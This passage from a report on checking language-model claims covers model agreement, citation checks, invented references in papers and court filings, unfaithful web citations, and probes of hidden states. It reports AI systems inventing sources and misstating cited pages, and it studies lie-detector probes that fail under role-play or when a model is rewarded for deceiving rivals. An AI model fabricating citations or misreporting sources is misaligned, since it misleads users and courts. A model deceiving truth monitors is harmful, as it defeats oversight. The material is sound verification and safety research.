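| Open question, scattered errors | 1% | 400 | 150 |

Agreement between models is strong evidence when their wrong answers vary widely, even if they tend to fail on the same questions. Asking two models "In what year did the bridge open?" is therefore a better test than asking "Did the bridge open before 1900?" or a multiple-choice question.

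An open question helps only if the models' wrong answers differ. Two models that learned the same popular misconception will repeat it even without a list of options. The same can happen with an invented title. Naser notes that once a nonexistent paper gets into a published reference list, other researchers may copy the citation. Later models can then learn it from several documents and agree that the paper exists.

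Asking a second model for titles was not clearly better than asking the first model again. Of the titles that one model produced in at least two of three tries, 88.9% were real, about the same share as for titles that two models named. Both checks work because the same invented title is unlikely to come up twice.

### Why consensus favors famous works

The models named the same real papers mostly because those papers are prominent in their training text. The real papers had a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the median for papers in these fields is between 50 and 100. Between 77% and 92% were free to read online, compared with about half of the published literature.

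Keeping only the titles that several models name therefore also removes real but obscure ones. By Naser's figures, 100 titles that only one model named would include 16 or 17 real papers, and a researcher who already knows the classics may be looking for those. Structural engineering, where much of the literature is behind paywalls, also had the highest share of failed citations of the four fields, at 50%, so agreement is likely to be hardest to get in the fields where users most need it.

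A second model's failure to name an obscure paper is only weak evidence that the paper is invented. Suppose the model would name a real obscure paper 2% of the time and a given invented one 0.1% of the time. If it names the paper, the likelihood ratio in favor of the paper being real is 20. If it doesn't, the ratio is about 0.98, which is so close to 1 that the user learns almost nothing.

### What would be independent

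An independent source is one that would not repeat the model's mistake. It could be a birth register for a birthday, a thermometer for a temperature, or an attendee for what happened at a meeting. These sources also make mistakes, but for different reasons than the model does.

Suppose a model gives 3 July as the birthday of a little-known chemist, and a birth register whose clerk got 2% of dates wrong gives the same date. If the model's date is false and the register is independent of it, they can match only if the clerk happened to write the same wrong date. There are 364 wrong dates, so the chance of that is 0.02/364, or about 1 in 18,000. If the model's date is true, the chance of a match is 0.98. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 18,000, so even a model that guesses most birthdays would almost certainly be right about this one.

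The calculation changes if the model learned the date from an obituary whose writer had copied it from the register, because the model would then repeat any mistake the clerk made. The match would still rule out a guess by the model, but it couldn't reveal an error in the register, and the chance of one would still be about 2%. To reduce that chance, the user would need a source that doesn't depend on the clerk, such as a letter from the chemist's parents.

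Many sources that look independent share a step with the model in this way. Two chatbots with web search may have read the same page. That page may be a copy of another, or its author may have used a chatbot to write it. A person who looked up the answer in a popular book may repeat a mistake that models learned from the same book. Spiro found tentative signs of this kind of overlap in forecasts. Across five topics, human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT appeared had a similar pattern to the models' biases (a correlation of 0.87, although five points are very few). Even so, the combined human forecasts were much more accurate than any of the three models' forecasts.

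A second model can provide independent confirmation if it has access to evidence that the first one lacked. If one model answers from memory and another reads the date in a scan of the register, the confirmation comes from the register, and the user can check the scan to see whether the second model read it correctly. Two models that both answer from memory provide no such source, even if different companies built them.

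Direct access can also mean being able to do something with the object. Biologists can break cells open, spin the contents in a centrifuge and recover nuclei and mitochondria more or less intact, but nobody ever managed to isolate a mesosome. They can then test whether the recovered nuclei and mitochondria contain the enzymes that their functions require.

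## How can the sources and citations a model gives be verified?

A citation is the easiest part of a model's answer to check because it points to a source outside the model, which the model can't change. The user can usually find out whether the cited work exists by searching for it, even without knowing the subject.

Finding a cited work shows only that it exists. A model with web search can attach a working link to a false claim as easily as to a true one, so a working link has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence that the claim is true. To get better evidence, the user has to open the page and compare it with the claim.

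### Six checks

| Check | Failure it catches | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The work exists | An invented paper, court case or web page | Find the work itself on the publisher's site, in a library or in court records |
| Authors, year and identifier belong together | A real title with the wrong authors, or a link to a different work | Follow the identifier and compare the details |
| The quoted words appear in it | An invented or altered quotation | Search the full text for a few distinctive words |
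| The claim appears in it | A real work cited for something it doesn't contain | Read the passage and the text around it |
| Its evidence supports the claim | A weak study, a retracted paper or an overturned judgment | Look at the method, the sample and any later corrections |
| It does not rest on unverified AI output | A real source that repeats a confabulation | Trace the claim back to the original measurement or document |

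An identifier is a code for one particular work, such as the DOI of a journal article or the reference number of a judgment. Checking first that a cited work exists saves effort, because the early checks are quick and a work that doesn't exist needs no further checking.

Software can do only some of the checking. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, that compares legal citations with more than 18 million in its collection. The tool catches invented cases, but someone has to read a real case to see whether it supports the point. Finding out whether a later court has overturned the case requires a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions.

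### Invented references in scientific papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, applied the existence check to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 onward. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles, and from three servers for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

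The matching took four steps:

1. A program extracted the title from each reference and looked for a sufficiently similar one in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of them.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked out the remaining entries that did not look like academic works, and the researchers excluded them. This left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The researchers extracted the unmatched titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
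4. They looked for the rest on Google Scholar, and accepted a reference if they found either the work itself or several papers that cited the same title.

A real reference can fail all four steps, perhaps because it is in an obscure journal or the program garbled its title. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the years before 2023 as a negative control. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so hardly any earlier references can have been invented by a chatbot, and the share that went unmatched shows how often the procedure fails for other reasons. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. The estimate of invented references counts only the excess over the earlier rate. If, for example, 1% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% in a later month, the estimate for that month would be 0.4%, though nobody could tell which unmatched references were invented.

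| Collection | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the August total, but the researchers examined only a 10% sample of its papers, and much of the estimate is therefore an extrapolation.

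The control can't rule out every other change after 2022. For instance, databases may not have caught up with the newest works, which would make recent references harder to match. But papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, which supports the view that models invented many of them. Zhao and colleagues think their estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, partly because they tested only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors would pass.

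These rates are far below those in experiments that ask models directly for references, including Naser's. Authors find most of their references in other ways, and they presumably catch some of the invented ones. Those they miss are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A list may therefore pass a few spot checks and still contain an invented reference. If one reference in 50 is invented, checking five at random will find it only 10% of the time.

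A familiar author's name doesn't show that a reference is real. When invented references named real people as authors, those people had published 68.8% more papers than the authors named in comparable real references. People who cited invented references tended to work alone or in small teams and to have published little before 2023.

Moderators and journals caught few of these invented references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and found a much higher rate of invented references there, 2.2% by August 2025. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in submissions got past moderation. Checking reference lists isn't the moderators' aim, so they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults. The researchers also checked the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched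 references. Of the invented references in the preprints, 85.3% were still in the journal version.

### One citation through all six checks

Suppose a chatbot claims that peer reviewers miss 85% of the references AI invents. It cites "Zhao and Wang, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026" and adds the quotation "current journal practices do not contain the problem".

1. Does the work exist? A search for the title leads to the full paper, so it does.

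2. Do the details belong together? The title, year and first author are right, but the paper has six authors and the chatbot named two. This is a clerical error, and it doesn't suggest that the chatbot had a different paper in mind.

3. Do the quoted words appear in it? Searching for "journal practices" turns up a slightly different sentence, in which those practices "do not reliably contain the problem". The chatbot dropped "reliably", which turned a partial failure into a complete one.

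4. Does the claim appear in it? The paper has the figure of 85.3%, but for biology preprints that ended up in one archive. The chatbot extended it to peer review in general.

5. Does the evidence support the claim? The researchers followed only preprints that journals published. If reviewers rejected other papers, the invented references in those papers never reached print, and the 85.3% leaves them out. Suppose that papers sent to journals contain 1,000 invented references, and that 400 of these are in papers that the journals reject. Of the other 600, 85.3% survive, or 512, so reviewers let through only about half of the total. Some of the unmatched references may also be real works that the databases lack, and reviewers had no reason to remove those.

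6. Does it rest on unverified AI output? GPT-4o-mini sorted some of the references. But the researchers checked many unmatched cases by hand, and any mistakes that GPT-4o-mini made at a steady rate would also appear in the years before 2023, so the baseline allows for them. The paper passes.

The citation is real, but it supports the narrower claim that when journals published biology preprints with apparently invented references, about 85% of those references stayed in. A user who stopped checking after finding the paper would have accepted the broader claim and the altered quotation.

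### False precedents in court

A copy of a court decision is evidence that the case exists only if it comes from somewhere other than the model, such as the court's own records. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers cited, without adequate checks, at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such rulings. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

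A more recent English case shows why a replacement citation needs checking too. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service decided to continue prosecuting a child. The written record of the decision referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal ruling, and gave it a full reference number. The child's lawyers received the record in October and discovered that the ruling does not exist. The High Court's judgment of 29 October does not explain where the citation came from. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the Guardian understands that it came from an AI response during an internet search.

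The prosecutor said that the reference should have been to *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision from 2009. That case exists, but the child's lawyers argued that the legal principles in the record couldn't be found in it either. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes the judges, who called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the child's challenge. The challenge depended on whether the principles themselves were wrong in law. The child's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the others.

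So a claim with an invented source can still be correct. When a citation fails, the user loses one reason to believe the claim and has to look for another, as the judges did. How much the failure counts against the claim depends on how often the model invents sources for true claims.

Corrections can repeat the original mistake. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing nonexistent cases in federal court in Nevada, then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. One invented citation suggests that nobody checked the list it came from, so the user should check every citation in the list and any added later.

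Deleting the false citation may not be enough either. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case described by the legal data company Vaquill, lawyers removed the invented cases but kept the statements of law they were meant to support. The court called this a coverup. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false legal propositions. Such edits make an error harder to find because they remove the case name or marked quotation that a reader could look up.

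*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database listed 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. The total was 712 eleven months earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). But the quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools.

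Some of it may instead come from delays in recording cases. Vaquill found 2,184 cases in the version of 10 October, so the database grew by 150 in about six weeks. Only 117 cases belong to the quarter that began on 1 October, which means at least 33 of the added cases date from earlier quarters. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of UK cases, which reached 100 entries in October. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), Lee warns that the list includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones, and provisionally places 64% of the entries in a category made up mainly of people who represented themselves. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with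 AI tools (Bot Mutiny, *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales*, 2026). These counts can't be used to work out an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

Models with web search can still misreport the pages they find. To measure how often this happens, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions to ten models with web search. The questions came from 28 online question-and-answer communities, on subjects from medicine to personal finance. The researchers then downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini grade how faithfully each citing sentence reflected its page, on a scale from 1 to 5.

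Of the 761,495 citations that could be evaluated, 30.6% scored 1 or 2, which counted as a failure. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst of the ten models. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all, so a user who opens the cited page will often see clearly whether it supports the claim.

Seo and colleagues also graded whether each page was a suitable kind of source for the subject. A personal blog might do for a cooking question but not for a medical one. On this test, 27.1% of the citations failed, and the models that did well on it or on the comparison with the page often did badly on the other. GPT-5 rarely chose an unsuitable source (8.0%), but 42.3% of its citations failed the comparison. The Claude Haiku model's citations matched their pages most often, but 30.1% of them were to unsuitable sources. In a third test,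 the researchers checked whether the page's purpose fitted the question. An advertisement's purpose usually would not fit. Only about 47% of the citations passed all three tests, as calculated from the published failure rates.

These figures depend on GPT-4o-mini's grades. On samples of 200 citations per test, its grades agreed well with the majority of three human judges, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The downloaded pages are a bigger worry. The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the distinct pages, and many of the missing ones were forums, so they think their failure rates are too low. That is plausible for the rate of unsuitable sources. But if a download missed part of a page, a faithful citation could look unsupported, which would make the 30.6% figure too high.

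Citations can be unfaithful partly because models don't always open the pages they cite. Search results include snippets, or short extracts from each page, and a model can answer from those alone. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models that received the same search results did this in 2.6% to 76.0% of cases, depending on the model. When they relied only on snippets, 6.4% of their citations were unfaithful, compared with 2.3% when they opened a page and cited it.

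The same study shows how informative it can be to open the page. On one set of questions, the models gave some answers that were out of date. The study reports how many citations were unfaithful for outdated and for current answers, and the table rearranges those counts:

| | Answer outdated | Answer current | Share outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation faithful to the page | 6 | 688 | 0.9% |
| Citation unfaithful | 27 | 6 | 82% |

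Of the 727 citations, 33 (4.5%) belonged to outdated answers. The share was 82% among unfaithful citations, a likelihood ratio of about 95 in favor of the answer being outdated, and 0.9% among faithful ones. Few of the checks in earlier sections are nearly as informative. However, the counts are small, and the check would be less informative if the cited pages were often out of date themselves.

Of these 727 citations, 4.5% were unfaithful, compared with the 30.6% that Seo and colleagues found. The types of question probably explain part of the difference. A model needs only one sentence from one page to answer a question about one current fact, whereas a long answer about a medical or financial problem gives it many chances to go beyond its sources.

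Other measurements fall between these two or slightly above them, but they count different things. In September 2026, Haus Research checked 1,826 citations that Perplexity, a language model search service, gave for factual claims about 210 technology companies. According to The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026), 34.7% of the citations led to pages that would not open or contained none of the cited figures. This share combines pages that contradict or omit the claim with pages that nobody could check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research systems that use retrieval.

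A model can also combine accurate pages into a false claim. The Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop its AI search summaries from associating two local publishers with scams and subscription traps. According to Techdirt, the court found that the AI had confused the publishers with other companies that did have such a record, and that the connections did not appear in any of the linked sources. When a claim connects two things, the user has to find a source for the connection itself, not just a page about each thing.

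### Sources that rest on AI output

A page can exist and contain the claim without being independent evidence for it, if its author got the claim from a model. This can happen even when the publisher is well known. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) covers a case involving one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms. Someone who accurately cites an invented finding from the KPMG report is still passing on a confabulation.

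Some publishers produce web pages in bulk for AI search services to find. An audit of Perplexity by Trellner Research found 215,128 machine-made pages of "best software" recommendations on three linked websites. The AI Downside reports that these sites had become the third-largest source of evidence for Perplexity's product recommendations. A user who opened several of the cited pages might find that they all agreed, but this would be no better evidence than agreement between two models trained on the same text.

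Invented references can build up a similar false record. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles on Google Scholar that correspond to no real publication but appear in the reference lists of other papers. Such titles can also pass their own matching procedure, which accepts a title if several papers cite it. This rule is sensible for an old book missing from every database, but it would also accept an invented title that one author took from a chatbot and others copied. The estimate of 146,932 therefore leaves out inventions that have spread widely enough to look established, and the procedure will miss more of them as they accumulate.

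To check that a cited work exists, the user should find the work itself, or at least a library or publisher's record of it, and not just other citations to it. To check the claim, the user can follow each source to the one it cites until they reach an original document, such as a dataset, a court record or a report by the people who made the measurement. The date can help, since a source from before late 2022 is very unlikely to contain a chatbot's inventions. If the citations end at a page that gives no source, or lead back to an AI summary, the user has no more reason to believe the claim than if the model had given no citation.

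## Can a model's internal states reveal its false claims?

When a model gives no source for a claim, its computations may still contain signs of whether the claim had a basis. Looking for these signs corresponds to Franklin's sixth strategy, trusting an apparatus because we understand how it works. Instrument builders use the same understanding to add diagnostics, such as temperature or voltage sensors. At OPERA, too little light was reaching the master clock, so a light meter at that connection could have exposed the fault without ICARUS. But only physicists who knew that weak light delays the timing signal would have worried about a low reading.

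Researchers can record every number a language model computes, but they have only partly worked out which of those numbers are related to whether its claims are true.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced for each token and computes a new list. These lists are the hidden states. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, has 80 layers, and each list has 8,192 numbers. The model uses the final list to compute the probabilities for the next token.

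A linear probe turns one of these lists into a single score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here the h's are the numbers in the hidden state, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5. If the probe's weights were 0.8, 0.3 and −0.6 and its constant were −0.2, the sum would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.8, which σ converts to a score of 0.69.

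Researchers train a probe in four steps:

1. They have the model answer many questions and label each answer true or false.
2. They record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer. Layers between the middle and the end of the model tend to work best.
3. A program adjusts the weights and the constant until false answers tend to get high scores and true answers low ones. The model itself doesn't change.
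4. They score the probe on answers that they kept out of the training.

The usual measure of success is the AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. If three false claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two true ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the false claim scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round gets 0. The percentages given earlier for semantic entropy on repeated errors are also AUCs.

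To learn how much a particular warning should count, we have to choose a threshold and divide the share of false claims that score above it by the share of true claims that do. The AUC doesn't give us this likelihood ratio.

### How a familiar name can set off a guess

A probe can work without anyone knowing why. Some researchers have instead tried to trace how a model comes to answer or decline. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mechanism involves features, which are patterns in the hidden states that correspond to recognizable ideas.

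Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default when it receives a question and push it toward declining. If the question contains a familiar name, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features. Claude therefore answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the model has little other relevant information. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The "known entity" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

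Anthropic's researchers could also produce a confabulation on purpose. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Michael Batkin, Claude fairly consistently answered that he plays chess. Other interventions had less effect than they expected. For instance, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may add artifacts.

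In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in small open models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Some directions were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. As a check, they tried 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" directions were active more often, as expected.

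To find out whether these directions affect the answer, they added them to the hidden states while the model was running, which is called steering:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the added direction. Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made refusals slightly less common. The experiment included ten random directions as a control, since any strong change to a model's internal states might disturb it. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

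This applies Hacking's strategy of intervention inside the model. It is good evidence that these features help cause refusals rather than merely accompanying them. But the features respond to whether a name is familiar, and a model can also make false claims about familiar people. When Ferrando and colleagues looked for a feature that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, the best they found in one small model had an AUC of 0.73.

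A model may also fail to decline a question even when its hidden states distinguish the invented entity in it from real ones. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction in the hidden states that perfectly separated invented entities, such as the country "Norlandia", from real ones. However, the hidden state's component along that direction pushed the output toward a made-up answer and away from a refusal. A probe could still use the direction to detect invented entities.

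### Detecting invented names as they appear

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score every token as the model writes, to detect invented entities such as names, dates and citations. They trained and tested the probes on thousands of long answers in which Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, had labeled each entity as supported or not. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

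The table gives their results for long answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The last three columns use a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of real entities. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | AUC | Invented entities flagged | Strength of a flag | Strength of no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long text | 0.71 | 39% | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
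| Probe with small additions to the model | 0.90 | 72% | 7.2 | 3.2 |

Suppose a long answer contains 100 entities, 20 of them invented. The best probe would flag about 14 of the invented ones and 8 of the real ones, so about 64% of the flagged entities would be invented. About 7% of the unflagged entities would also be invented, so the flags can help a reader decide what to look up first, but the rest would still be worth checking.

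The labels contain errors too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a test with planted errors, the labeling procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Random labeling mistakes would make the probes look worse than they are. But the procedure also counted an entity as invented if the search found too little information about it, so if a probe learned to flag obscure real names, some of its false alarms would count as correct.

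The kind of text used for training also matters. Short trivia answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, but probes trained on them scored about 0.10 AUC lower on long text than probes trained on long text, however many examples they had. Probes trained on long text trailed by less than 0.05 when tested on short answers. A developer who tests a probe only on short questions will probably overestimate how well it does on the long answers that people read.

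Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a score passed a threshold and substituting "I don't know" for its answer. Without this intervention, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing the wrong answers also removed about half of the right ones.

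### Do hidden states show truth or recall?

The main objection to all this is that a probe may detect whether a model is recalling something it learned, and not whether the result is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in the training text, so the wrong answer draws on a strong association, as a right answer would. (Their example of a right answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. In fact he taught law there and went to university elsewhere, so the association is strong enough to mislead people as well.)

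They tested the idea on two small open models, using 12,293 incomplete sentences about facts from the database Wikidata:

1. They had the model complete each sentence and marked the answer right or wrong.
2. They repeated the run while blocking attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, so that information about the subject's name could not reach the rest of the sentence.
3. They measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the next token. If a wrong answer's change was above the average for right answers, they classed it as associated with the subject, and otherwise as unassociated.

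For LLaMA-3-8B, this gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from right answers. The AUCs were as follows:

| What the detector used | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
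| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The probes distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers well, but associated errors poorly. Training LLaMA to decline questions gave a similar result. It declined 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% of the associated kind after training on associated errors.

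Part of the overlap comes from how the groups were chosen. Associated errors by definition depend on the subject much as right answers do, so a detector based on attention was likely to have trouble with them. But right answers and associated errors also behaved alike when Cheang and colleagues scrambled the hidden states directly, a test they had not used to sort the answers. The AUC of 0.69 for the last token is above chance, so "mainly recall" describes the results better than "only recall".

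This limits a probe more when the subject is popular. Among the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of the wrong answers on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. A low score from a probe is weaker evidence of truth when the claim is about a popular subject, though a user can also look up such claims most easily.

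If the model repeats these errors across samples, resampling will miss them too. A detector of invented entities will also miss an error like "Obama was born in Chicago", because Obama and Chicago are both real.

### Probes that follow a role or an instruction

A probe meant to detect truth can pick up other things besides recall. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier truth and lie probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. The 8,916 answers came from three open models, which each answered every question once as an ordinary assistant and once in character.

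In the first test, the true answers followed an ordinary prompt and the false ones followed a role-play prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the role-play. In the second test, the researchers placed both answers after the same role-play prompt. A third test set truth against obedience. It asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, and compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. The table gives the AUCs of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

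| Training examples for the probe | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | Truth against instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

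The first two probes did well when the two answers had different prompts, but scored below chance when the prompts were the same. On the third test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the exception scored 0 on another test. These probes had apparently learned to detect obedience to instructions, which usually coincides with truth because models are trained to be honest.

The researchers built the last probe in the table themselves and trained it on cases in which truth and instructions conflict, so its perfect score on the third test is unsurprising. Its result under role-play is more impressive because its training examples included no role-play. Even so, other misleading cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes scored nearly 1 on all the tests designed to reveal such cues, including the one with brackets, but only 0.17 when both answers followed a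 role-play prompt.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses a simple game to show why this happens. The prompt contains a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model gets a reward for telling it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained to read the secret from conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had hidden the truth.

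With allies, the true number and the number that the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the training examples can't show which one the probe has learned to read. With rivals, they are always opposite. For any one probe trained only on allies,

AUC for the true number + AUC for the prescribed answer = 1

An AUC of 0.006 for the truth is therefore an AUC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples. The secret was in the prompt, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. The game doesn't show that a probe could recover a fact the model had learned only in training.

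A probe that does well on known cases can still fail on others. For one wording of the instructions, two probes were both right on every test conversation with an ally, so that test could not show which one to trust. On conversations with rivals, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Ordinary conversation can have similar effects. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers replayed role-play conversations to a model, including one in which it came to describe itself as a god. The direction in the model's internal states that separated factual from nonfactual answers still did so for general questions, but it reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation. Testing a probe partway through with general knowledge questions would have missed this reversal.

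### A probe is also an instrument

A probe can produce artifacts of its own, so it needs the same kinds of checks as a telescope or a spectrometer. It has to be tested on claims already known to be true or false, with the two groups matched in prompt, tone, length and the fame of the subject. Otherwise a good score may reflect a difference in one of these features rather than in truth.

A simple negative control is to test how well a program detects false claims without access to the hidden states. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) evaluated 22 detection methods on 12 open models and six sets of test questions. In four of the sets, the prompt contained both the right answer and a false one. On one of these, HaluEval, comparing the wording of the two answers gave an AUC of 0.98 without using hidden states. A probe with a similar score on that test may be detecting only differences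 in wording.

In the other two sets, models had written their answers freely, and wording alone did no better than chance. On one of these sets, HaluBench, two probes trained on labeled examples reached about 0.91, while methods that needed no labels stayed near chance. An AI model had labeled the HaluBench answers, so its mistakes could affect the result. On the other set, RAGTruth, which tests answers based on supplied documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, so a user who wants to catch misread documents still needs to open them.

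Another control is to measure how much hidden states add to information that is easier to get. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added them to a combination of the prompt, the answer, the probabilities of its tokens and the agreement between repeated answers. When models had to recall code numbers from catalogs of hacking techniques and software weaknesses, hidden states raised the AUC by only about 0.004. There was little room for improvement, because for one model a program given only the code numbers already scored 0.98. The same invented numbers could appear in both training and testing, which made them easy to recognize. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, hidden states added about 0.039 for a Llama model. A probe may still be worth using where the gain is small, because it doesn't require the model to answer each question several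 times.

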